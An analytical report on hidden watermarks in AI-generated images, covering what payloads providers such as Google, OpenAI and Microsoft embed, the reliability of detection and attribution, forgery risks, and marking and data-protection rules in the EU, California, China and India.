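Google has published far more than Microsoft about how its watermark works, but it hasn't said what number, or payload, it puts in a picture from Gemini. Gowal and colleagues explain that they need a payload because one watermarking system has to serve several image models and several partners. Within Google, the payload can show which model made a picture, so engineers don't have to build a separate detector for each model. When Google provides the system as a service to other companies, different payloads distinguish those companies, not the people who type prompts.

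Gowal and colleagues write that adapting the payload lets them serve different "generative models, users and deployment scenarios", but they don't explain whether "users" means companies or individuals. They discuss systems that give every user a number only as other researchers' work, which they criticise for including few details and no redundancy. They also suggest that a detector could compare a damaged payload with all the payloads in use and abstain if more than one fits. That would be practical for a few hundred models and partners but very awkward for a billion accounts. The evidence in the paper therefore points towards marks that identify models and companies, although Gowal and colleagues never rule out user identifiers.

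*Spymarks, not Watermarks* (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from the paper. It points out that SynthID-O's 136 bits could hold a 64-bit database number, with 72 bits left for error correction, and warns that the number could lead to a user's name, address and even political party. The arithmetic is correct, but SynthID-O is the version Google offers to partners. Gowal and colleagues don't give the payload size of the version in Google's own products.

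Capacity is also poor evidence of what a company puts in the payload, since almost any watermark that carries a message has room for a user identifier. The argument in *Spymarks* implies that nearly all such watermarks are tracking devices, including one whose bits record a model's version. The capacity does show that Google's partners would have room for user identifiers if they wanted them.

Even if a watermark encoded only an image's origin, Google might still be able to trace the image to an account. Gowal and colleagues explored storing fingerprints of generated images as a second check against forged watermarks, and they say a company would need rules on how long to keep them. If the company also stored the account that made each image, a fingerprint search could find the account without any identifier in the pixels. They don't say whether Google stores fingerprints of Gemini's images,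 or what it would keep with them.

### What OpenAI's checker returns

OpenAI also uses SynthID and has been more explicit about user information. It says that its provenance signals contain no details about the user and that its public checker doesn't identify who created a picture. OpenAI describes the watermark as a way to tell whether OpenAI encoded the image, so something in the mark, or in how the detector reads it, must distinguish OpenAI's pictures from Google's.

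According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, a check for SynthID returns a result ("detected" or "not_detected") and fields for the model and the time of generation. Either field can be empty, and both are empty in OpenAI's example of a detected watermark. The guide also tells developers not to infer a prompt, an account or a creator from the result.

This is good evidence that OpenAI doesn't offer its checker as a way to identify people, but weaker evidence about what the payload contains, because the checker may not return everything it reads. OpenAI says its signals contain no details about the user, but that would also be true if they carried a random request identifier. The most natural reading is still that the mark records only the image's origin, and OpenAI could confirm this or rule it out by publishing the payload format.

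The time field could help identify a user even if the watermark contains no information about them. A service that generates 10 million pictures a day makes about 116 a second. If its watermark recorded the time to the second, an employee with access to the logs could narrow a picture down to about 116 requests, then probably identify the right one from the prompts. In OpenAI's sample result, the metadata includes the time to the second. The guide doesn't explain where a time reported for a SynthID watermark would come from.

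### Optional logos and compulsory hidden marks

On 14 August 2026, a week before Li published his analysis, Google let users of its Gemini app remove the visible watermark from images, videos and songs. Thurrott's *Google Gemini Users Can Now Hide Watermarks on Their AI-Generated Media* (2026) notes an exception for countries whose laws require the visible mark. The hidden SynthID watermark and the C2PA metadata always stay, according to a Google post quoted by Android Authority (2026). Josh Woodward, the Google vice president in charge of the app, calls this a balance between "creative control and safety" in TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark* (2026).

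Visible marks are also optional in Microsoft 365. Microsoft tells its customers that a setting in their privacy dashboard adds a logo or label to AI content, and that the metadata discloses the use of AI even if they leave the setting off.

| Product | Visible mark | Content Credentials | Hidden mark in the pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint, images made on the user's computer | Optional | Always added | Always added, but missing from the help pages |
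| Microsoft 365 | Optional | Always added | Not mentioned in the help page |
| Gemini | Optional in most countries | Always added | Always added and disclosed |
| ChatGPT | On request, in the prompt | Added to supported images | Added to supported images and disclosed |

Office Watch believes that Copilot "almost certainly" hides identifiers in images across Microsoft 365, but the only evidence it offers is Li's work, which covered Paint and Photos.

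Gemini and ChatGPT users can find out that a hidden mark exists, but not exactly what it contains. Google also gives Gemini users no way to turn it off, so their consent is fairly limited. A Gemini user can make an informed choice to remove the logo that viewers see, but has no such choice about the mark that software reads.

Some people are happy with that arrangement. *Omni cannot be used as a tool for production of any kind*, a complaint on Google's developer forum, expresses indifference to the invisible watermark and objects only to the Gemini logo, because it makes the output unusable for work. This is one customer's opinion, and the customer may have assumed that the invisible mark shows only that AI was involved. Someone could reasonably accept a hidden "made with AI" label but object to a number that can be traced to their account.

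### Identifiers in other products

Adobe's TrustMark can also carry an identifier for each picture, and Adobe documents this openly for developers. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which maintains open-source tools for Content Credentials, publishes sample code that repeats the identifier in the manifest. Li had to reverse-engineer Paint to find the same arrangement there.

TrustMark could also help people discover marks they can't read. The initiative describes a "signpost" mode, in which TrustMark carries a number from C2PA's list to show that the picture also contains another company's watermark. InvisMark is number 19 on that list. If Microsoft added a signpost to Paint's images, anyone with the free TrustMark decoder could learn that an InvisMark was present, even without being able to read it. A company that wanted to keep its watermark secret would leave the signpost out.

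Douban, a Chinese social network, has gone further and put user identifiers in images, though not in AI-generated ones. kay-a11y, who examined the marks, writes that when a member takes a screenshot of a post in certain groups, the app hides the member's user ID, the post's ID and the time in the picture. The pattern is almost invisible until someone increases the contrast with ordinary image software. Even then, members can't read the user ID because it is encrypted. Douban tells people in some groups about the mark and what it contains, so they can decide not to take the screenshot. Paint's help pages have no such warning about its number, though on the evidence so far that number reveals less.

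### What outsiders can check

Li could follow the identifier from the server's reply to the pixels because Paint runs on the user's computer. Gemini's encoder runs on Google's servers, so outsiders can't take it apart. Researchers could still test for a repeated user identifier by using two accounts to generate thousands of pictures from the same prompts. They would then train software to tell the two sets apart. If the software succeeded and nothing else about the accounts differed, the pixels would probably contain something tied to the account. Failure would prove much less, because the signal might be too faint for the software to learn. The test would also miss request identifiers, which change with every picture.

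A finding about Paint could go out of date without any change to the program. Watermarker.dll checks only that the payload is exactly 16 bytes long, so it would accept a fixed number for each account if Microsoft started sending one. Users who compared the metadata of a few pictures would notice the repetition, unless Microsoft encrypted the account number differently each time.

Inspection can't show whether Microsoft keeps a linking record. Finding out would take a detailed statement from Microsoft, an auditor with access to its servers, or a court case in which the records appear. Office Watch advises people who don't want a Microsoft identifier in their pictures to install Stable Diffusion themselves.

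## How reliably a watermark identifies its source

A watermark can misidentify a picture's source even when we know exactly what information it carries. A detector might find a mark in an ordinary photograph, or misread the identifying number and point to the wrong customer. Somebody might also have added the mark to frame a customer.

Attributing an image to someone is harder than detecting a watermark in it. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (2026) points out that attribution depends on whoever holds the register of identifiers. A system that detects watermarks very well can still be bad at attribution.

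### How often detectors find the mark

The strongest published results come from DeepMind's own test of SynthID-O, the partner version. Gowal and colleagues applied 30 kinds of everyday edit, including rotation, compression, filters and added text, to 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection. They set one detection threshold for all the edits, at which the detector wrongly flagged an average of 0.1% of unmarked pictures under the harshest settings. Many earlier studies chose a new threshold for each edit, which makes a watermark look more reliable than it would be in use, when the edits to a picture are unknown.

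When the strength of each edit varied at random, the detector found 99.98% of the marks. At the harshest settings it found 99.72%, and 98.06% when several edits were combined, which was the hardest category. The decoder read the payload less reliably, getting 99.59% of the bits right at random strengths but only 89.46% under the harshest combinations. At that rate about 14 of the 136 bits are wrong, so software would need good error correction to recover the payload.

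These results are excellent for ordinary changes to an image. But they come from the company that makes the watermark, and the test didn't cover the version in Google's own products or deliberate attempts to defeat the watermark.

*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) reports an independent test of OpenAI's use of SynthID. OpenAI's checker found the watermark in 36 (18%) of 200 pictures that people had posted on X in late April 2026, all apparently from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. But OpenAI had only just begun to add the watermark. None of the 145 pictures posted before 25 April had one, while 36 of the 55 posted from that day on did. Each of the other 19 may have been made before the change, come from another tool, or had its watermark damaged by X's processing, and the test can't show which.

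Ali also checked 200 photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr by early 2014, long before AI image generators, and the checker flagged none. Because the sample is small, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 1.83%, or about one photograph in 55. Kazempourradi and colleagues calculate that showing a rate is below 0.1% takes 3,688 unmarked pictures with no errors.

Their own benchmark shows that a watermark can confirm a suspected source much more reliably than it can identify an unknown one. They marked 85 images with one setting of Pixel Seal, Meta's 256-bit watermark, and compressed them as a website might. The decoder still read 98.8% of the bits correctly, and every image passed a test for the number they expected to find, but all 256 bits were right in only 31.8% of the images. An investigator who already suspected one account could have confirmed the match every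 time, while one who had to read the number and look it up would have failed about two times in three unless the system could tolerate some errors.

### The chance of naming the wrong user

Tolerating errors means accepting near matches, and some near matches happen by accident. Suppose a provider gives each customer a random string of $k$ bits and then decodes a picture that has no watermark. The decoder still returns $k$ bits. If they are random, all $2^k$ strings are equally likely, and $\binom{k}{i}$ of them agree with a given customer's string in exactly $i$ places. If the provider accepts $t$ or more agreeing bits as a match, the chance that the picture matches that customer by accident is

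$$P=\sum_{i=t}^{k}\binom{k}{i}\frac{1}{2^{k}} .$$

If each of $N$ customers has a probability $P$ of being falsely matched to an image, the expected number of false matches is $N\times P$. Pautov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) use the same reasoning in *Spread them Apart* to set an upper limit on the risk of accusing the wrong customer, and note that the limit holds even if one customer's result depends on another's.

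If a detector allows one bit in eight to be wrong in a 32-bit string, at least 28 bits must agree. The chance that an unmarked picture exactly matches a given customer's string is one in 4.3 billion. Allowing up to four errors means that 41,449 different strings count as a match for each customer, which raises the chance to about one in 104,000. A service with a million customers should therefore expect about 9.7 false matches for every unmarked picture it checks, though longer strings would greatly reduce that number.

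| Bits read | Agreeing bits needed | Chance for one user | Expected false matches, a million users | Expected false matches, a billion users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 28 | 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.7 | 9,650 |
| 48 | 42 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.05 | 50 |
| 64 | 56 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0003 | 0.28 |
| 136 | 119 | 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The 48-bit row matters because researchers still propose strings of that length. *CLaW* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assigns 48 bits to each user and sets its matching threshold with the same kind of calculation. With a billion users, it would have to allow far fewer errors than one in eight bits, and so would fail to identify more of the damaged pictures.

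Choosing the closest match can still link an unmarked picture to a user. Pautov and colleagues choose the user whose watermark differs from the extracted one in the fewest bits, and name no one if two users tie. With 32-bit watermarks and a million users, an unmarked picture would match about ten users, and one of them would often be closer than the rest.

The figures in the table are for a single picture. A service with a million customers and 64-bit strings would be fairly safe from false matches if the police occasionally sent it a picture. If it scanned a million unmarked pictures from the web, it should expect about 280 false matches.

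The chance that a named person is innocent can be much higher than the chance of an accidental match with any one customer, though the two are easily confused. Suppose the police send 1,000 pictures to a service with a billion customers and 64-bit strings. Half came from the service, and the decoder correctly traces 95% of those. The other half have no mark, but each has about a 24% chance of matching at least one customer. The service would produce 475 correct matches and about 121 false ones, so roughly one in five matches would name the wrong person, even though the chance of an accidental match with any particular customer was less than one in three billion.

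A design like SynthID's would prevent most of these errors because its detector can first check whether a picture has any watermark. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would reject nearly all of the 500 unmarked pictures before anyone looked up a number. If the payload is also long, chance matches shouldn't be a serious problem, provided the bits behave as the formula assumes.

### Why real decoders don't behave like coin flips

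The formula treats each bit from an unmarked picture as a fair coin flip. Gowal and colleagues say this usually describes real decoders poorly, so DeepMind sets its threshold from measured scores. When Fernandez tested the audio watermark WavMark by decoding 10,000 ordinary speech samples, the results leaned heavily towards zero, and he concluded that the theoretical guarantee on false positives didn't hold in practice.

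If a provider assigned its customers' strings at random, a bias like this wouldn't change the average risk, but it would concentrate the risk on particular people. Suppose a decoder returned a zero for 80% of the bits it read from unmarked pictures. A customer whose 64-bit string contained 48 zeros would face about 4,000 times the risk in the table. She would face that risk each time anyone checked an unmarked picture, so the decoder could wrongly identify her repeatedly. Investigators might then take the repetition as further evidence against her.

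Error correction can also cause false matches, because it treats any string close to a valid one as a damaged copy. Kazempourradi and colleagues ran the decoders for Adobe's TrustMark on 85 unmarked images, each in four versions (untouched, compressed, shrunk and cropped). Depending on the TrustMark variant, the decoder reported a valid number for at least one version of 5.9% to 15.3% of the images, and in 2.1% to 4.4% of all tests. Random bits should pass TrustMark's error correction only about once in 500 tries, so the bits decoded from these images apparently weren't random. Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend checking for the expected number instead of accepting any valid one.

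*WARP* has a more encouraging result for TrustMark. It compared thresholds from the formula with thresholds based on 100,000 unmarked images and found almost no difference in detection at false positive rates of 1% or less, although a statistical test showed that the bits weren't fully independent. The two findings are compatible because *WARP* compared pictures with known random messages, and uneven bits tend to average out in that kind of test. 100,000 images are also too few to confirm risks as small as those in the table's lower rows. By the method behind the figure of 3,688, confirming the 64-bit risk directly would take about 13 billion unmarked pictures.

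A weakness of measured thresholds is that they depend on which pictures the engineers used to set them. *SERUM* (2026) set a threshold using AI-generated images and tested it on two collections of real ones. The detector wrongly flagged 0.24% of the first collection and none of the second. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) set thresholds for a 1% false positive rate from only 100 unmarked images, and the actual rates on 500 other images differed from 1%. An expert who gives a court a false positive rate should say which pictures it came from and whether the disputed picture resembles them.

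The computer used to decode a watermark can also affect the result. Kazempourradi and colleagues decoded the same compressed files, mostly video clips, on two kinds of processor and found that some watermark bits changed because the machines converted colours slightly differently. With good error correction, a few changed bits would rarely matter, but in a borderline case the defence's expert might fail to reproduce the prosecution's match.

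### Forgery and false accusation

Forgery is more dangerous than coincidence because the forger can choose whom to blame. Suppose a teacher has posted harmless AI cartoons under her own name, and the service that made them puts a user identifier in every picture. A man who wants to get her fired tries to copy her mark onto a racist poster and send it to her school. If he succeeds, the service's decoder will correctly read her identifier from the poster. All the bits may match, so the calculation above would make the case against her look overwhelming, because it accounts only for accidental matches and not for deliberate copying.

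Cao and colleagues distinguish a watermark's robustness, its ability to survive changes to the image, from its security, which includes resistance to forgery. A watermark can be strong in one respect and weak in the other. Most of the tests above measured only robustness, so a detection rate of 99.72% is no evidence that a watermark is genuine.

Researchers have forged several published watermarks under laboratory conditions. According to *Reject and Report* (2026), an attacker may need only one watermarked image, which they can get from anyone who posts AI images publicly. One existing defence tested in the paper still accepted up to 46% of one type of forgery. When that defence did reject a forgery, it gave the same result as for an unmarked image, so the victim had no evidence that someone had tried to frame her. *Reject and Report* proposes a detector that can report a suspected forgery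 as a separate result.

None of this shows that anyone has forged SynthID's mark on a large scale. DeepMind designed the mark to be hard to copy. It has also explored a fingerprint check, which would reject the forged poster if the service had never generated a similar image.

The kind of identifier also affects how well an innocent person can defend herself. If the mark on the poster contains a request identifier, and the company still has the prompt, the record might show that the request was for a cat in a party hat. If the mark contains only a user identifier, there is no particular request to compare with the poster. The records that could clear her also make her traceable, so a company that deletes them early protects her privacy but removes part of her defence. An origin-only mark avoids this problem, because a forger can't use it to blame a particular customer.

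The company itself could also produce a false mark. Susser and colleagues explain that most current AI watermarks use the same key to write and detect a mark, so anyone who holds the key could mark new pictures. A court would have to trust the company's staff and security, much as it trusts a laboratory that handles DNA samples. Researchers are working on watermarks that outsiders could check but not write.

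Forgery also helps guilty people. Ali describes the "liar's dividend", in which someone confronted with genuine evidence dismisses it as AI-generated. A forged AI mark on a real video would make that lie more convincing. Ali links this to an older defence in computer crime cases, that someone else did it. Once a court hears that researchers can forge watermarks, a man who made a threatening picture can claim that someone framed him. If the watermark match is their only evidence, prosecutors may struggle to disprove this claim.

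### When the watermark and the metadata disagree

A picture can carry both a watermark that marks it as AI-generated and a properly signed manifest that doesn't mention AI. Both pass verification because software normally checks them separately. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* calls this an "integrity clash". It can happen without anyone breaking the cryptography, since C2PA doesn't require the signer to state that AI made the picture.

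| | Detector finds no AI watermark | Detector finds an AI watermark |
|---|---|---|
| **No valid manifest** | Origin unknown | Probably AI-made or AI-edited, with no history |
| **Valid manifest** | Only the signer's account of the origin | The manifest either agrees with the watermark or contradicts it |

*Authenticated Contradictions* tested a program that compares an image's watermark with its manifest. The experiment turned 500 AI-generated images into 3,500 test files with different combinations of watermark, manifest and ordinary image damage, and the program sorted every file into the right category. Software can therefore spot a contradiction easily, at least when it has access to the watermark's decoder. But the experiment used no real photographs, so it can't show how often an honest photographer would trigger a false alarm.

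A contradiction also doesn't show which signal is wrong. The signer may have hidden the use of AI, or a photographer might have removed a lamp post with an AI tool and then signed the picture in another program that recorded only its own edits. Someone might also have forged the watermark on a genuine photograph, or the detector might have made a mistake. If a website always trusted the watermark over the manifest, forgers could easily discredit real pictures. If it always trusted the manifest, a dishonest signer could pass off an AI picture as a photograph.

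The sensible response is to show both results and investigate the disagreement, since a reader who sees only one result wouldn't know there was anything to investigate. An investigator could ask the photographer for the original file, look for other pictures from the same camera, or ask the AI company whether it has a record of the image. OpenAI's checker reports on metadata and SynthID together, so a careful user can notice when they conflict.

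### Who remains traceable

Critics of traceable watermarks argue that determined abusers will escape while ordinary users stay identifiable. Much of the evidence supports them. DeepMind's figures show that a good watermark survives the crops, filters and compression that ordinary people apply. Gowal and colleagues say that perfect security against deliberate attacks is impossible, and they aim to make the important attacks as difficult and expensive as they can. *Authenticated Contradictions* cites a proof that attackers can remove a broad class of invisible image watermarks, and describes a winning competition entry that removed several kinds while keeping image quality high.

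Some weaker marks don't survive routine changes. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that a strong form of one ordinary edit left every version of TrustMark no better than guessing. So some abusers will escape identification by luck, and some innocent people will lose a mark they wanted to keep. Anyone who plans ahead can also avoid a watermark by choosing a generator that doesn't add one.

The critics' division between abusers and ordinary users is too neat, because traceability depends on how much people know and how carefully they plan, and neither is a reliable sign of guilt. Someone who makes a humiliating picture on impulse, with an app already on his phone, will probably leave a readable mark, while an activist with technical help could escape a government that wants to trace her.

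Supporters reply that a watermark can be useful without stopping everyone. Susser and colleagues compare the problem to online disinformation, where many scholars have given up on perfect enforcement and try to make bad content harder and slower to spread. A skilled person may easily remove one watermark, but removing them from many pictures takes more effort. If that discourages even some fraudsters, fewer people will lose money.

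That is a good argument for marking images, but a weaker one for identifying users. The large-scale measurement that Susser and colleagues propose needs only a mark of an image's origin. They warn that personalised marks would allow surveillance, which could become the main commercial reason for adopting watermarks. They also expect more people to strip marks that companies use to ban or police content than marks used only for measurement. If so, adding user identifiers could make the origin marks less useful, because people who wouldn't care about a label saying "made with AI" might remove one that leads to their account.

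A provider could settle much of this by reviewing every confirmed case of serious abuse over a year. It would count how many pictures came from its service, how many still had a readable mark, and how many of those marks led to the right account. It would also need to count the cases it could have solved without the mark, using a stored image, a fingerprint or a search of its prompts. Suppose a mark led to the right account in 300 of 1,000 cases, but the provider could have found 250 of those accounts anyway. The mark's added benefit would be 50 cases, which the provider would have to weigh against every false match and every lawful user who was traced.

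Researchers would also need to track abuse across the whole market. If reports of abuse fall at one service after it announces that it can trace its users, some offenders may have stopped, while others may have moved to an unmarked generator. Comparing several services before and after the announcement could help distinguish these effects. Nobody seems to have published figures of either kind. The critics are probably right about skilled and patient offenders, but without such figures nobody can say what share of the harm they cause.

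### What a match can prove

If the mark is genuine, the decoder read it correctly and the company's records are accurate, a match shows which company's system made or edited the picture. It also shows which request or account the picture came from if the mark carries an identifier.

Tracing a watermark to an account does not show who typed the prompt. A family or design studio might share the account, or someone might have stolen the password. Network addresses and device records could help narrow the possibilities, but they are separate evidence and can also be wrong.

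The match also can't show who spread the picture. A woman might generate a joke image of a flooded airport for her brother, who posts it as news. His copy carries the same mark as hers, which leads to her account. If spreading the false report is an offence, an investigator who stops at the account will accuse the wrong person. The social network's upload records would be much better evidence of who posted it.

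In court, lawyers can question the company's expert about this uncertainty, and the defence can call its own expert. Susser and colleagues worry more about places without such protections. They give the example of a professor who hears that there is a 68% likelihood that a student's essay contains AI text and concludes too confidently that the student cheated. A school or employer that received a name from an image service could make the same mistake, and the accused person might never see the evidence.

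A second source of evidence reduces the danger. Ali combined OpenAI's watermark check with four AI-image classifiers and tested them on the 400 pictures. Of the real photographs, 28% were flagged by at least one of the five. Requiring two to agree lowered that to 2% and still caught 91.5% of the AI pictures. Requiring three removed the false alarms in this small sample but missed 31% of the AI pictures. Ali compares requiring agreement to Scots criminal law, which requires a second independent source for crucial facts. However, the classifiers can only support the claim that AI made a picture. To support the claim that a particular person made it, investigators would need evidence such as a draft on her computer or a message from her about it.

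A match also doesn't show whether the picture is misleading. A teacher might use AI to draw an accurate diagram of the heart, and a charity might use it to hide the faces of real refugees in a real photograph. Both pictures would carry the mark. Young and colleagues stress that even fully validated provenance doesn't prove that content is true. Someone can mislead people about a riot by posting a genuine photograph from a different city with a false caption, and a watermark detector will find nothing.

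## What the law requires of providers and owes to users

The European Union, California, China and India all require AI companies to mark the images their systems generate. None of them requires the mark to identify the user, though their marking rules don't forbid it. They differ mainly on whether the mark must carry a unique number and what records companies must keep about their users.

| | Mark must show AI origin | Mark must carry a unique number | Records about users |
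|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | No | No general duty to keep prompts |
| California | Yes | Yes, but the law doesn't define it | No duty in the marking law |
| China | Yes | Yes, a content number in the metadata | Verified accounts and some compulsory logs |
| India | Yes | Yes, where feasible, to identify the provider's system | Providers may have to disclose a user's identity |

### The European Union

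Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic images in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect them as AI-generated or manipulated. An origin-only mark is enough, because the article doesn't require a number for each picture or any information about the user. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt, so a program that sharpens a photo needn't mark it.

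The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. An amending regulation, which came into force on 27 July according to the law firm Cooley, gave systems already on the EU market four more months. That grace period ended on 2 December, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A company that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

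The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, details how companies can comply with the law. Signing is voluntary. According to the Commission, companies that sign can rely on the Code to show that they comply, while others must satisfy national regulators that their own methods are adequate.

By September 2026, 95 organisations had signed the Code's section for providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs (European Commission, 2026). Adobe, Midjourney and Stability AI weren't on the list. The total is a poor measure of how many image generators follow the Code, because makers of marking tools can sign too, and the list also includes Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council.

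Signatories to the Code normally have to mark an image twice, with signed metadata and an invisible watermark. The metadata must record whether AI generated or manipulated the image. Companies may also add their own name, the name of the AI system and the time. The Code encourages them to leave out privacy-sensitive information unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it.

That advice covers metadata, and the Code's part on watermarks has no equivalent. A signatory could therefore hide an account number in an image's pixels without breaching the Code, although data-protection law would still apply. The omission is strange because users can read and delete metadata far more easily than a watermark.

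Another clause in the Code might discourage hidden identifiers. If a watermark contains additional information, signatories must include that information in their detector's results. Read literally, this would force a company that hid account numbers in its images to reveal the number to anyone who checked an image. A regulator probably wouldn't insist on that for personal data, and the Code suggests giving experts more detail than the public. But the clause should make it harder for signatories to avoid disclosing what their watermarks contain.

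Under the Code, companies may keep fingerprints or logs of the images they generate, but they must let users see the logging policy and control what the company keeps and for how long. The Code expressly creates no general commitment to retain prompts. A company that runs an online detector must delete each uploaded picture immediately after checking it, though it can keep minimal traffic logs for a limited time to prevent abuse. Police, journalists and researchers are entitled to unlimited free checks.

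Article 50(2) does little for ordinary viewers. Ball (2026) argues in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that a company can comply fully while someone who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. Article 50(2) also does little for the person who made the picture, since it doesn't require the company to tell her what the payload contains.

### California

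California requires more than a mark of origin. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), also known as SB 942, was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but a 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed it to 2 August 2026. On 30 September 2026 another amendment, SB 1000, became law with immediate effect and rewrote much of the Act.

Under the current text, published by the news organisation CalMatters (2026), a generator must put a hidden disclosure in every image it creates or alters, unless the alteration is minor, such as cropping. The disclosure must give, directly or through a link to a permanent web page, the company's name, the AI system's name and version, the date and time, whether the system created or altered the image, and "a unique identifier". It must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as is technically feasible. This requirement favours a mark in the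 pixels, although the Act doesn't name a method.

The Act doesn't define "unique identifier". The natural reading is a number unique to each picture, which in practice would be a request identifier. A number that identified only the AI system would add almost nothing to the system's name and version. But the Act doesn't require the number to identify a user, or the company to keep a record linking the two.

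Paint's GUID fits this description well. Recovering lost Content Credentials is still a good explanation for the GUID, but Microsoft now also has a legal reason to number pictures.

SB 1000 also removed a threshold of a million monthly users, so the Act now covers any generator publicly available in California. For a service with few users, the generator's name and the exact time a picture was made might be enough to identify who made it.

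The Act limits what a company's public detector can reveal. The original version banned detectors from showing "personal provenance data", which included unique information about a device, system or service that someone could reasonably associate with a particular user. SB 1000 deleted that term. A detector now can't show personal information unless the person concerned has expressly agreed, after receiving a notice that the information can't be retracted from copies already in circulation. It must still show "system provenance data", which by definition can't reasonably be associated with a particular user.

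It isn't clear which rule covers the unique identifier. If the company keeps a record linking it to an account, the identifier is probably personal information under California's broad privacy law, and the detector should withhold it. Without such a record, it looks more like system provenance data, which the detector should display. Withholding the identifier might therefore be a sign that the company can trace it to an account, though a cautious company could withhold it anyway.

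The Act bars the company from using the detector to collect personal information from people who check pictures, or from the pictures they upload, beyond what it strictly needs to comply. But the Act doesn't stop the company from embedding an account number in a picture and reading it with separate internal software.

SB 1000 also prohibits companies from making access to an AI system depend on personal information "beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with this chapter". Taken literally, this could stop a company from requiring an account, as Microsoft does for Paint's image generators, because companies can follow the marking rules without one. Legislators more likely wanted to stop companies from using those rules as an excuse to demand people's names. *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, restates the prohibition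 without settling which reading is correct, and no court seems to have interpreted it.

From 1 January 2027, large platforms will have to look for provenance data that follows common standards and show it to users. A companion law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), doesn't require them to keep or display personal information when they do so. But it bans them from knowingly stripping digital signatures, and the exception for personal information doesn't apply to that ban. California defines a digital signature as a method that identifies the user or entity vouching for the signed information. A social network that removed a signature to protect an anonymous filmmaker could therefore break the law.

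From 2028, new cameras and phones must by default embed the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version, and the time. This list is shorter than the one for AI generators and does not include a unique identifier.

The European and Californian rules take a similar general approach, and the chairs of the EU group that wrote the Code's provider section called them "aligned" in a statement in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). The rules differ on identifiers, since an image without a unique number can comply with the EU's rules but not with California's.

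### China

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. Article 5 requires a hidden label in the file's metadata that records the use of AI, the provider's name or code, and a content number. The Measures encourage companies to add a digital watermark but don't require one.

A social network that finds such a label, or otherwise concludes that a picture is AI-generated, must add its own name or code and another content number to the metadata. The file can then contain one number from the service that made the picture and another from the platform that distributed it. Investigators with the right records could use the platform's number to find the uploader, who may not be the person who made the picture.

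The content numbers don't identify anyone by themselves, but other rules help link them to users. Since January 2023, China's regulations on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated media, have required services to verify users' real identities before letting them publish, and to keep logs. A company can trace a picture to a verified person if its logs include the content number, which the 2025 Measures don't expressly require.

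Under Article 9 of China's labelling Measures, a provider can leave the visible label off a picture at a user's request if the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling it. The provider must then keep logs for at least six months, including information about who received the unlabelled picture.

Chinese users do get some notice. Article 8 requires the user agreement to explain how the service labels AI content.

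### India

India's amended rules for online services took effect on 20 February 2026. A service that lets people create realistic synthetic images must label them visibly. It must also embed permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism, including a unique identifier, as far as technically feasible.

The identifier must identify the "computer resource" of the service that made or altered the image. This refers to the provider's system, so one number shared by all its images would seem to comply, and a separate number for each image probably would too. The wording doesn't require either kind of number to be traceable to a user.

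The same amendment nevertheless requires services to warn users that they can be identified over unlawful synthetic content. Where the law allows, the service may disclose a user's identity to the victim. Older rules require online services to give authorised investigators information within 72 hours of an order. Linking an identifier to an account would make these disclosures easier, but the 2026 rules don't require companies to link them.

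### When a number in the pixels is personal data

Beyond the marking rules, a company's duties to its users in the EU depend heavily on whether a hidden identifier counts as personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A number can make someone identifiable without their name. Whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them.

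The EU's Court of Justice applied this test to IP addresses in *Breyer* (2016). A German man had objected to government websites storing his IP address. The website operator couldn't identify him from the address alone, but his internet provider could. The court held that the address was personal data for the operator if the operator could legally obtain the provider's information. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the court confirmed that coded data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone.

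Microsoft has the user's identifier and prompt when it issues Paint's GUID, so the GUID is almost certainly personal data for Microsoft. It stays personal data for at least as long as the company keeps a record linking it to the user. If Microsoft deletes that record, the GUID probably stops being personal data, unless the company could restore the link another way, such as by comparing the picture with stored prompts.

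The GUID in a Paint picture probably isn't, on its own, personal data for a stranger who finds the picture on a forum, because he can't search Microsoft's records. It is less clear whether the GUID is personal data for someone who could get those records through a court. For example, a restaurant owner whose business suffered from a fake picture of rats in her kitchen might have a legal route to them, much as the website operator did in *Breyer*.

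A fixed user identifier is almost certainly personal data for the provider, while a mark that records only an image's origin isn't personal data by itself, since millions of people's pictures can carry the same one. Dobler (2026), in *Welche GUID steckt in KI-Bildern aus Microsoft Paint?*, raised the GDPR question about Paint within days of Li's analysis, but no data-protection authority seems to have ruled on it.

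### Which legal basis could cover the number

The GDPR requires a legal basis for processing personal data. A legal obligation can be that basis, but only for processing that the law makes necessary. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated images, but not with a unique number. California law does require one, but the GDPR recognises only obligations under EU or member-state law. A company that numbers its images everywhere to comply with California law therefore needs another legal basis in Europe.

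A company can also process data that it needs to fulfil a contract with the user. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice interpreted this narrowly, requiring the processing to be objectively indispensable to the service. Stable Diffusion can generate images without a GUID, so Microsoft would struggle to rely on this basis.

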